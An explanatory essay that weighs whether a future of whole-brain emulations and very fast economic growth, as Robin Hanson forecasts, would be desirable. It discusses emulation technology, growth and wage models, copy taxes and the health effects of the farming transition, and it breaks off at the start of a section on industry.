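# Would a Future of Whole-Brain Emulation and Rapid Economic Growth Be Desirable?

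## The scenario and what it is compared with

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would copy a particular person's mind into software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in enough detail to build a computer model that thinks and behaves as that person would. No one has done this for any animal yet, including humans. The idea gets attention because software is easy to copy. Anyone with the file for one emulated person and enough computers could run a million copies of that person.

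Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has done the most to work out the consequences. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that fast, cheap copying would make the emulated population explode and push wages down while total wealth rose. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). "Em" is his word for an emulated person running in software. Hanson judges the em world to be good on the whole. Many of his readers disagree, often more with that judgment than with his forecast. Someone can believe that competition would produce this world and still not want it, or find it appealing but doubt that it will arrive.

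### Copying a brain without understanding it

The procedure has three steps: scan a brain, model each type of cell in it, and run the combined model on a computer.

Today's scanning methods destroy the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section and marks the synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, and people check the tracing. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), estimates that a human brain has 170 trillion synapses and that each takes about 100 bits to describe, or roughly two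 petabytes for one person's wiring.

Nobody can work out how the cells behave from the wiring alone, so the modelling step supplies a rule for what each type of cell does next, given its present state and inputs. The simplest rules treat a neuron as a point that adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, while more elaborate ones track the ion channels in its membrane. Researchers set the numbers in these rules by recording from living brains. They also need rules for how connections strengthen and weaken over hours and days, which djbinder sees as the critical uncertainty. Without such rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, it would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person, much as someone might change after long exposure to a drug.

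To run the model, engineers load the scanned wiring into it and connect it to a robotic or virtual body. The body is necessary because an emulation cut off from the world would, Hanson expected, go mad or attempt suicide.

None of this requires a theory of how thought works. Hanson compares it to porting, in which programmers move an old program to a new kind of machine. They need to understand the language the program is written in, but not what the program does or why. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses. The argument depends on those units having limited internal states, interacting in limited ways, and forming a system that tolerates small errors. People who copied a mind without understanding it could not redesign it either, so ems would keep human motives and habits, which shapes all of Hanson's later predictions.

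Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs without reproducing their causes. A language model trained on a person's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Hanson's forecast requires only that ems act as the original people would, so it does not depend on the separate dispute over whether they would be conscious.

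### What software allows that bodies do not

An em's owner, or the em itself, can copy it exactly. This produces two people who start with the same memories and skills and then diverge. An employer can train one worker and copy that worker for as many jobs as there are, or copy a whole team that already works well together. Copies can also serve as backups. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so they would lose only a few minutes of memory in an accident.

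Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. He calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em. A kilo-em would experience about two years and nine months in one calendar day. A physical body able to keep up with a kilo-em's mind would be about a millimetre tall, which is one reason most ems would live in virtual reality.

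An em can copy itself to do an afternoon's work and delete the copy when the work is done. Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs, and he predicts that ems will think of a spur's end as a stretch of life they chose not to remember rather than as a death. A thief who steals one copy of a mind can run it anywhere, and in his 1994 essay Hanson imagined millions of pirated copies tortured into slavery in secret, with no bodily marks as evidence.

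### The competitive em scenario

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard physics, economics and social science, one topic at a time, to describe a whole society. He usually picks the most likely value for each unknown, but sometimes just picks the simplest.

The result is a world of trillions of ems in a few dense, hot cities, with an economy that doubles in weeks. Almost all of these ems are copies of a small number of humans. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person and known by a single name, such as John. The people copied would be about as select as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, because employers who can hire any number of copies of the best candidate have little reason to hire the second best.

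These people work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, mostly in virtual offices. Competition between copies holds their pay near subsistence, which for an em is the cost of hardware, energy and upkeep. This poverty need not involve hunger, sickness or physical pain, and Hanson imagines ems spending their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Most have a subjective age of fifty or more, near their peak productivity. After a few subjective centuries their minds grow too rigid to compete, and they retire to very slow and therefore very cheap hardware.

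Spurs, which are short-lived copies of ems, do most of the work. They are created at the start of the working day and stop or retire by its end, and many of their tasks take an hour. So most ems are copies that will not live another day, and anyone judging this world has to take a view on that.

Biological humans cannot earn wages, because an em does any job for less. But they can own assets, and the economy grows so fast that even a shrinking share of it quickly makes its owners rich. Hanson compares biological humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. He advises readers to hold assets other than their ability to work, which implies that anyone without such assets is in danger. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in a review for Econlib (2016) that the book gives only about 2% of its space to biological humans, and that Hanson describes them as "sidelined" and then wonders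 why readers are afraid.

The em era lasts a year or two by the calendar. In that time a typical em, which Hanson takes to be a kilo-em, experiences one or two thousand years. The book covers only this era, so judging it does not settle the value of the future it leads to.

Four assumptions hold the picture up:

- Ems are cheap to make and to run.
- Markets are competitive and regulation is weak. In particular, no government or alliance effectively limits copying, which Hanson thinks would take strong worldwide surveillance.
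- Nobody can usefully redesign an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks.
- Emulation arrives before human-level AI. Hanson judged from the rate of progress at the time that AI would be less than halfway there when ems appeared.

Hanson briefly considers departures from these, including laws against copying, faster progress in AI and stronger global government. In the book, he expected at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if the key assumptions held, and at least 5% overall.

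### The technology in late 2026

Neuroscientists now have excellent maps of very small brains, but their recordings of brain activity are incomplete for every animal. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest in September 2026, a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) gives its size as more than 166,000 neurons. Maps of mammal brains cover only tiny pieces. Zanichelli and colleagues report one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and one cubic millimetre of human cortex, around a millionth of the brain, in which people had fully checked just 104 cells. Recordings of activity lag further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once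 at the level of single cells, and recordings of the worm cover only about half of its neurons. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

Raw computing power is not the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a report led by Maximilian Schons, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the researchers had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show individual cells, so the network matched a human brain in size but did not reproduce one. Schons argues that a real emulation needs an accurate connectome, realistic neural activity, hormones and other chemical signals, and connections that change with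 experience. No existing model has all four.

The most publicised attempt so far is a virtual fruit fly that the start-up Eon Systems showed in March 2026. It walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, walked on and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company presented this as a complete brain emulation connected to a body. Eon Systems' later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined a published model of about 140,000 simplified neurons to a published virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensations to the brain model and commands back to the body. A real fly's brain sends commands to its body through more than a thousand neurons, while the virtual one uses a handful, and the team chose by hand how strongly each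 should affect movement. Separate controllers, trained earlier to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. The fly's visual system runs but has little effect on its behaviour, and the team calls its activity "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

So the demonstration supports only the claim that a connectome with crude model neurons can reproduce some links between sensation and action, which is narrower than the headline. Eon Systems itself warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system, which shows that local circuits distributed through the body coordinate behaviour. The brain alone may therefore be a poor guide even to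 a fly's behaviour.

Schons thinks a convincing emulation of a fly-sized brain could come in three to eight years. His optimistic guess for a human brain is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Generic emulations would be a scientific triumph, but they would be of little use to the employers in Hanson's scenario, who want copies of particular, unusually productive people.

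### AI has come first

Hanson's assumption about the order of events has failed. AI systems already write software, draft documents and do research for pay on an enormous scale, while nobody has yet emulated a fly. AI may well make emulation possible. By Schons's figures, Google's tracing software PATHFINDER has already cut the human labour of checking neurons by a factor of about 80. But tissue takes weeks to prepare and cultured neurons take months to mature, no matter how intelligent the scientist is. djbinder estimates that human emulation would come at least six months after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual job a person can), and more realistically over a year after.

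If ems arrive at all, they will therefore enter an economy where machines already do much of the mental work. That leaves two versions of the scenario.

One is *ems by default*, in which competition still produces ems in great numbers because they are worth their cost for some kinds of work. Hanson defends this version. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his estimate of the probability that the scenario will prove a useful guide, from at least 5% to 80%, and argued that it stays relevant even if ems earn only a tenth of world income soon after they appear. He measures time from when an em becomes as cheap as the median human worker.

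djbinder calculates that one em running on today's chips would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mostly for memory, and would cost around $40,000 an hour at 2026 prices. It could run at perhaps five times human speed, compared with the thousand times that Hanson takes as typical. The world's entire stock of AI hardware at the end of 2026 would support about 2,000 such ems. Hanson assumes cheaper hardware than this, but cheaper hardware would also make AI cheaper. The brain evolved under chemical and physical limits that engineers do not share, and much of what it computes has nothing to do with office work. djbinder concludes that ems will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual labour, and for ordinary jobs that seems more likely right than wrong.

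The other version is *ems by choice*, in which people make ems after advanced AI exists because they want a human being and not merely the work. For example, a dying person might hope to continue as an em, or a society might want more human minds in its future. The number of ems, their speed and their quality of life would then depend on whoever decides to make them and on what the law allows. Wages would not necessarily be near subsistence, but they could be if ems were free to copy themselves and had to earn their own living.

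The difference affects how much of Hanson's detail still applies. He derives the spurs, the thousand clans and the long hours from asking which ems would sell best. If nobody makes ems to sell their labour, most of those predictions are no longer well supported, but the facts about copying, speed and deletion do not change.

### Desirable for whom, and compared with what

Asking whether this future would be desirable means asking two things at once.

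The first question is for whom this future would be desirable. In the same year, a biological human who owned shares and one who didn't would fare very differently. So would an em from a successful clan, a retiree running slowly, and a spur with an hour left. Billions of people would have few or no em descendants, because no employer would want to copy their minds. Caplan's complaint about the 2% is basically about whose lives Hanson counted. Hanson answers that readers should at least try to see the em world as its residents would, and nearly all of them would be ems.

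Whether the em world is desirable also depends on what it is compared with. Most readers instinctively compare it with the present, continued indefinitely. By that comparison, the em world offers vastly more people and wealth, but those alive now lose their central place. This may be the least useful comparison, since the arrival of AI has made an indefinitely continued present hard to count on. If the em world is instead compared with the best future that people could realistically achieve, its defenders have to justify every harsh feature that better laws or a slower start might have avoided. Human extinction sets a far lower standard, and the answer then depends on whether em lives are worth living at all and on what the em era leads to. A person can consistently think the em world much better than extinction and still a terrible waste of what was possible.

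The final comparison is with loss of control, a lasting state in which humans can no longer control powerful AI systems or an economy run by them. Ems seem to have an obvious advantage over such systems because they begin as copies of human minds and keep human motives. But biological humans would not control an em economy that doubles every few weeks either, and if competition is intense enough, the ems themselves might not control it.

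## What economic models predict about growth, wages and wealth

Hanson's predictions of very fast growth and near-subsistence wages sound contradictory, but both follow from one change: factories would be able to make workers.

### Why growth would speed up

A factory can build a machine in weeks, but a worker takes about twenty years to grow up and train, and spending more money does little to shorten that. When businesses reinvest their profits in machines today, there are no extra people to run them, so each new machine adds less to output than the last. Further growth then depends on more people, better education or new technology.

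Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the change into one equation:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, and *L* is human labour. *M* stands for machines that can do anything a human worker can. The plus sign means a business can use a machine wherever it would have used a person. Factories can make both *K* and *M*. Once machines far outnumber people, doubling *K* and *M* roughly doubles output. That leaves twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last.

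Ems and AI-run robots would both count as part of *M*, so the growth argument gives no reason to prefer ems. If AI has already automated most work by the time ems arrive, most of the acceleration will have happened without them.

The speed of growth then depends on how fast factories can duplicate everything, including themselves. If all the world's factories, power stations and computers could together produce their own value in two months, and their owners reinvested all the output, the stock would double in about six weeks, because new factories would start producing before the two months were up. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take twelve weeks. How fast the workers think makes little difference, and Hanson lists the belief that it makes a large one among the myths about growth.

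### How fast factories could multiply

Hanson forecasts that the economy would double every few weeks, and his main evidence comes from machine shops. According to a passage in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, a machine shop today takes roughly one to three months to make a set of machines as varied and valuable as its own. Older designs for systems that would copy themselves almost completely needed 6 to 12 months. Hanson infers that present-day manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he expects innovation to shorten this further. He also bases his forecast on the pattern of past growth eras.

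But a machine shop does not make its own steel, electricity or roof. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts, tests the idea on the whole American supply chain. It uses government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. These data can be used to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work.

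If plants ran their present hours and nobody consumed anything, the economy would double in about 1.2 years. Running plants round the clock would shorten this time, while construction delays and costlier fuel and ore would lengthen it. With these adjustments, the estimated doubling time is between nine months and 1.2 years, or between 1.2 and 2.2 years if people also consumed a normal share of output.

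These figures assume today's production methods, which engineers chose when labour was expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices and other facilities needed only by human staff, substitutes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, again assuming no consumption. An engineer commenting on that post got about five weeks from a cruder calculation, mainly by making all the machinery five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale. Smaller machinery would suit ems, who could have tiny bodies, but nobody has built such an economy.

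*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, reaches similar conclusions. It estimates that fully automated factories could replicate about once a year with current physical technology, and it projects doubling times of days or weeks only at a later stage, with nanotechnology. A doubling time of about a year therefore has good support if machines can do all the work, and several months is plausible. Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks would require manufacturing technology that does not yet exist.

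Slow physical processes matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose factories could produce their own value in one month. With no delays, the economy would double in three weeks. If each new factory took three months to start working, the doubling time would be two months. Doubling the factories' productivity would then cut that only to about six weeks, because most of the time would be spent waiting for new factories to start. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as current best practice for a large plant.

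Energy is a tighter limit than metals. The same series finds that poorer ores of copper, nickel and iron would slow growth only slightly, but that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. An economy that doubled every month would reach that size in two months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about ten months to a year and a half, not counting delays or consumption.

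Sunlight also limits growth. The Earth receives roughly nine thousand times as much energy from the sun as people now use, enough for energy use to double about 13 times. An economy that doubled every month would reach that limit in just over a year unless output came to need much less energy. Hanson does expect ems to run on extremely efficient computers, and his em era lasts only a year or two. The limit therefore does not rule out his scenario, but it does mean that growth this fast would have to be brief.

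### Hanson's formal model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gets a slower figure by adapting a standard textbook model of growth. In its simplest version,

growth = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *h* is the growth of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The Greek letters measure how strongly output responds to human labour (*α*), ordinary capital (*β*) and computers (*γ*). Hanson sets *a* at 1% and *h* at 1.5%, and has computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. With *α* at 0.25, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, much as the real one did.

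When computers can do human work, labour's share of 0.25 shifts to computers, so *α* falls to zero and *γ* rises to 0.27. The model's growth rate rises to 45% a year, which doubles the economy every 18 months. Growth is faster because the falling price of computers affects a much larger part of the economy, and because more of the economy's output helps to produce further output.

That result depends heavily on *p*. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that the price of a given amount of processor performance fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. With an 8% fall, Hanson's equation gives growth of about 14% and a doubling time of five years. But when Hanson lets technology improve with production experience, even a little automation makes growth accelerate without settling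 at a steady rate. The model therefore supports a large speed-up more strongly than any particular growth rate.

### Why wages would fall

In 1994 Hanson explained the fall in wages with the example of an em who practises contract law and doesn't mind either way whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, who would start from scratch while the original kept her job, spouse and possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what the copy could earn. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own hardware, as long as its pay would cover the repayments.

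The same reasoning applies to the second copy and to the thousandth. She keeps making copies until pay falls to the lowest wage she would accept for a copy. By then, most lawyers who want more than that have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her. This can happen even if few ems think as she does, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

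As an invented example of this process, suppose that clients spend $1 billion a year on contract law whatever the price, and that 10,000 human lawyers share it equally. An em costs $5,000 a year in hardware, energy and upkeep, plus $1,000 in loan repayments. The lawyer will make a copy only if the copy would have at least $2,000 left over, so each copy must earn at least $8,000 a year.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly pay | Left after hardware and loan |
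|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $94,000 |
| 20,000 | $50,000 | $44,000 |
| 40,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |
| 80,000 | $12,500 | $6,500 |
| 125,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

The human lawyers leave well before the last row, and ems take their places. Clients get twelve and a half times as much legal work for the same money. Of the $1 billion, $625 million pays for hardware, energy and upkeep, $125 million goes to lenders, and the ems keep $250 million. If a rival em would accept $500 after these costs, copying starts again and continues until pay falls to $6,500.

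In practice this would take longer than the copying itself. Hanson notes that people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues. He adds that early ems would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A family of copies might also limit its numbers to keep its price up, as software companies do, but it could not stop other families from undercutting it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than four times the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful mental tweaks. In the example, that means no more than $20,000. According to the passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, this requires that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Extra pay for talent would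 mostly disappear too, because a brilliant em costs no more to copy than an ordinary one, and employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

The figure of 1,000 is a judgement, and nobody has measured how many highly capable people would accept such terms for their copies. Hanson thought in 1994 that few would, but he expected their copies to multiply until they dominated the workforce.

Copying might never begin if AI stays cheaper than ems, as djbinder expects. If AI could do a year of contract law for $500, clients would not pay an em $8,000 for it, so nobody would copy ems to do that work.

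The same competition from AI removes the floor under wages. In Hanson's scenario, pay cannot stay below the cost of running an em, because employers need ems. If employers can use AI instead, pay could fall below that cost. Ems made for reasons other than work would then need savings, a patron or public support to stay alive, unless enough customers insisted on a human mind.

### When computers can do all the work

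In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies where such an economy ends up. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. For physical work, he counts energy together with computing power.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, has to expand or become ever more valuable if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and literature.

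Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. To see why, suppose that only people ran the power grid. Everything else would grow with computing power while the grid stayed the same size, so extra work on the grid would become more and more valuable until it paid to move computers there. People might still work on the grid too, but each of them would add only as much as a certain quantity of computing power. Leaving supplementary work aside, output becomes

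*Y* = *A* × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace all human workers)

A worker's wage therefore settles at the value of the computing power needed for the most computationally demanding part of the job. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise computers would take over their work too. Wages stop rising while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

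According to Restrepo, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so all living people together perform about 10^26 to 10^28. He cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a figure of roughly 10^22 for the world's AI hardware, which matches a million brains at most. Computing power would still have to double between 13 and 20 times to equal humanity's.

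Hanson says that the share of income going to wages would rise in an em economy. This seems to contradict Restrepo, mostly because the two label an em's pay differently. An em is both a worker and a running computer, so Hanson counts its pay as wages, while Restrepo would count it as income from computing. In the lawyer example, most of that pay goes straight to whoever supplies the hardware and energy.

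Restrepo also proves that total human wages cannot fall below their level in an economy with no computing power. Suppose some workers set up a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. If they could produce more there than they added to output outside, moving them would raise total output. In a competitive economy, workers are already employed where they add the most to output, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

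The proof covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose. It also assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the possible damage is limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and land. Thompson and colleagues are less confident. They add that today's workers already live with partial automation, and moving to full automation might not help them.

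In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show why that starting point matters. In their model, automation raises wages at first because workers doing the remaining tasks have a growing number of machines to help them. Once machines can do every task, workers lose that advantage and wages collapse. In their basic equations, wages then equal what people would earn with no machines. Wages can therefore fall far below today's level without violating Restrepo's rule.

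Korinek and Suh find that wages can instead rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. Successful emulation would rule that out, because a computer that can emulate a person can do any mental task a person can. Emulation would also weaken the exception in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, where people keep physical jobs because skills such as walking and handling objects need too much computing power. An em with a good robot body would have those skills, and the cost of running it would cap the wages of the people it competed with.

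Jobs that customers or laws reserve for humans could still support wages. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Hanson gets the same result by supposing that people keep a fifth of labour's former role, perhaps because customers see being served by a real human as a sign of status. Wages then rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would survive a big enough difference in quality, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child. Thompson and colleagues point out that human struggle is much of what people pay to see in sport, so the preference might survive there.

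### Who would get richer

If an economy doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that grew at the same rate would have about $41 million after a year. Even if the fund doubled only every two months, it would be worth $640,000. Someone whose only income is wages could lose all of it over the same year.

Faster growth also reduces the wealth a person needs to live on investment income. An income of $2,000 a month takes $480,000 if investments return 5% a year, $24,000 if they double every year, and $2,000 if they double every month. These figures hold only if the law still protects human property and if rent, food and energy do not become much more expensive. The second condition is doubtful if data centres and em cities compete with people for land and power.

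In 1994, Hanson claimed that almost everyone could be better off. Total wealth would rise, so people who held a bit of every kind of asset, including shares in firms that lend to ems, would gain more from their investments than they lost in wages. Ems who made many copies of themselves would have less wealth per copy, but he compared them to parents who choose to have children even though they would be richer without them.

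But most people's main asset is their own future work. Hanson suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. This works only while buyers expect people to earn those wages. Now that AI can translate, investors would offer less for thirty years of a translator's earnings than they would have in 1994. People needed to make the exchange before the threat to their wages was obvious, and hardly anyone did.

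Governments could compensate people who lost their wages. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the growing output, and Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Paying $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would take about two-thirds of the world's present output, but only about 8% once the economy had doubled three times and less than 0.1% after ten doublings. Even if the economy doubled every year, three doublings would take three years, and people without wages could not wait that long for help. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power. They would then be in a good position to block such payments.

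### Taxing or limiting copies

Hanson thought that if voters demanded action, governments should tax ems and their copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax, but still faster than without ems. He thought it would be hard in practice to identify the losers. In a footnote, he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would be a tax on the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

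In the lawyer example, suppose the government charges $8,000 a year for each em lawyer. The ems were already working for the least they would accept, so copying now stops when pay falls to $16,000. Each em still keeps $2,000. The cost falls on clients, who pay twice as much for each lawyer, though still far less than the original $100,000. The number of em lawyers drops from 125,000 to 62,500. The tax raises $500 million, or $50,000 for each of the 10,000 displaced humans. Once demand for legal work doubled, it would replace their whole former income.

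So Hanson's claim holds, at least in this simple case, but his footnote needs correcting. A tax known in advance would mainly burden clients and reduce the number of ems, without making the ems who did exist any poorer. A surprise tax on existing ems would be much worse, because many have only a little to spare.

A tax on em copies would be hard to enforce. Ems can travel over ordinary communication lines, so a country that taxed copies could lose them to one that did not. An outright ban would have the same weakness unless it covered the whole world. Taxing computers would be easier than taxing copies, since large data centres are hard to hide and slow to move. Hanson argued in 1994 that delay would increase inequality, because cheaper hardware would let the first few ems fill almost every job before others could compete.

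An economist can estimate how such a tax would affect prices, wages and the number of ems. Whether to adopt it also depends on whether 125,000 ems living on $8,000 a year would be a better outcome than 62,500 ems and 10,000 well-compensated humans. Output figures cannot settle that, because an hour of legal work adds the same amount to output whether the lawyer enjoyed it, hated it or felt nothing.

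## What earlier jumps in growth did to people's lives

Growth in world output has sped up sharply at least twice, first when people took up farming and again when they built factories. Hanson uses these jumps to forecast another. They are also the only cases where we can check how ordinary people fared.

### A sequence of growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson divides the past two million years into eras, each with its own steady doubling time. He fitted curves to 54 estimates of total world output. For the time before humans, he used the growth of the largest animal brains.

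| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The forecast comes from dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the size of an earlier speed-up. If the next speed-up matches one of the last three, the economy will double every 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

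Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list, predicts that the next jump will come within about seventy years and that the economy will then double every 7 to 16 days. In its example, the world economy grows by 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Finney pointed out a tension with another Hanson essay, which argued that the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer. Hanson's best answer is that about 70% of world income pays for human labour, so a machine that replaced workers would matter far more than cheaper energy or land.

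### Weaknesses in the pattern

Three speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, and only two remain if we exclude the one that starts from brain size, which is not a measure of economic output.

The industrial doubling time is also partly hypothetical. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. In his model, this was the middle of a slow transition, with growth still rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. But growth had already started to slow. *Hyperbolic growth*, an online post, lists a 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, followed by one that took 20 years and another that took even longer.

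Hanson tried a second model, which fits the data almost as well and adds a stage between farming and industry. It predicts a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When he fitted both models only to data from before 1900, the second predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the first, which gave the two-week forecast, predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

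The early data are poor too. Hanson had just two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. The economist Brad De Long estimated early world output from population, relying on the fact that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Because his estimates already treat living standards as roughly constant, they can't show whether early people's lives got better or worse.

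Some researchers think growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets bigger, instead of jumping between separate eras. A contributor to the online discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity* built a model of this kind. It gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820, so he accepts that growth may have come in jumps. But he thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may not improve on informal argument. He also points out that Hanson's method can be applied again after the next era. Dividing that era's two-week doubling time by 150 gives an economy that doubles about every two hours. Hanson expects physical limits to end the series within a few decades of the next jump.

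In one abstract of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and "weakly" is about right. Past jumps in growth make another large one believable, but they are much weaker evidence of whether doubling would take weeks or a year. The supply-chain estimates of several months to a year rest on better data.

### Farming fed more people and often fed them worse

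About four million people lived on Earth ten thousand years ago. Hanson estimates that farming then multiplied world output nearly 200-fold, and almost all of the gain went into feeding more people.

Archaeologists can use skeletons to study how those people fared. Adult height partly reflects food and illness in childhood. Hunger or disease can also interrupt the growth of tooth enamel and leave a visible defect.

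People generally got shorter when they began farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. Ancestry does not fully explain this, since early European farmers were shorter than expected from their genes. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025) reports that the frequency of enamel defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40% to 70% as farming began. The researchers who found this blamed infections in denser settlements and seasonal food shortages. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) adds that early farmers ate a narrower range of foods and ran a higher risk of famine.

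In some places, the damage lasted for thousands of years. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described stunted growth followed by 6,000 years (about 240 generations) of gradual recovery.

The pattern was not universal. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) notes that in many regions foragers and farmers differed much less than older studies suggested, and in a few places people even grew taller. Enamel defects are also ambiguous, because they form only if a child survives the illness. A higher rate of defects may therefore reflect either more illness or better survival. Still, the evidence of worse childhood health is strong for many regions. We do not know how early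 farmers felt about their lives.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, argues that nobody chose farming for humanity, which would explain why it spread even if it made so many people worse off. Assadi explains that farmers got more food from each piece of land, so they could support larger populations and usually won when they fought foragers over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or start farming. Assadi therefore objects to the writer Jared Diamond's description of agriculture as the worst mistake in human history, because a mistake requires someone to have made a decision.

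The shift to farming is the closest precedent for the competitive em scenario. Output and population rose enormously, but the typical person's health got worse, and the people harmed by the change were not the ones who eventually benefited. One important difference is that the farmers suffered from hunger and disease, which Hanson's ems would not.

### Industry raised pay, but late

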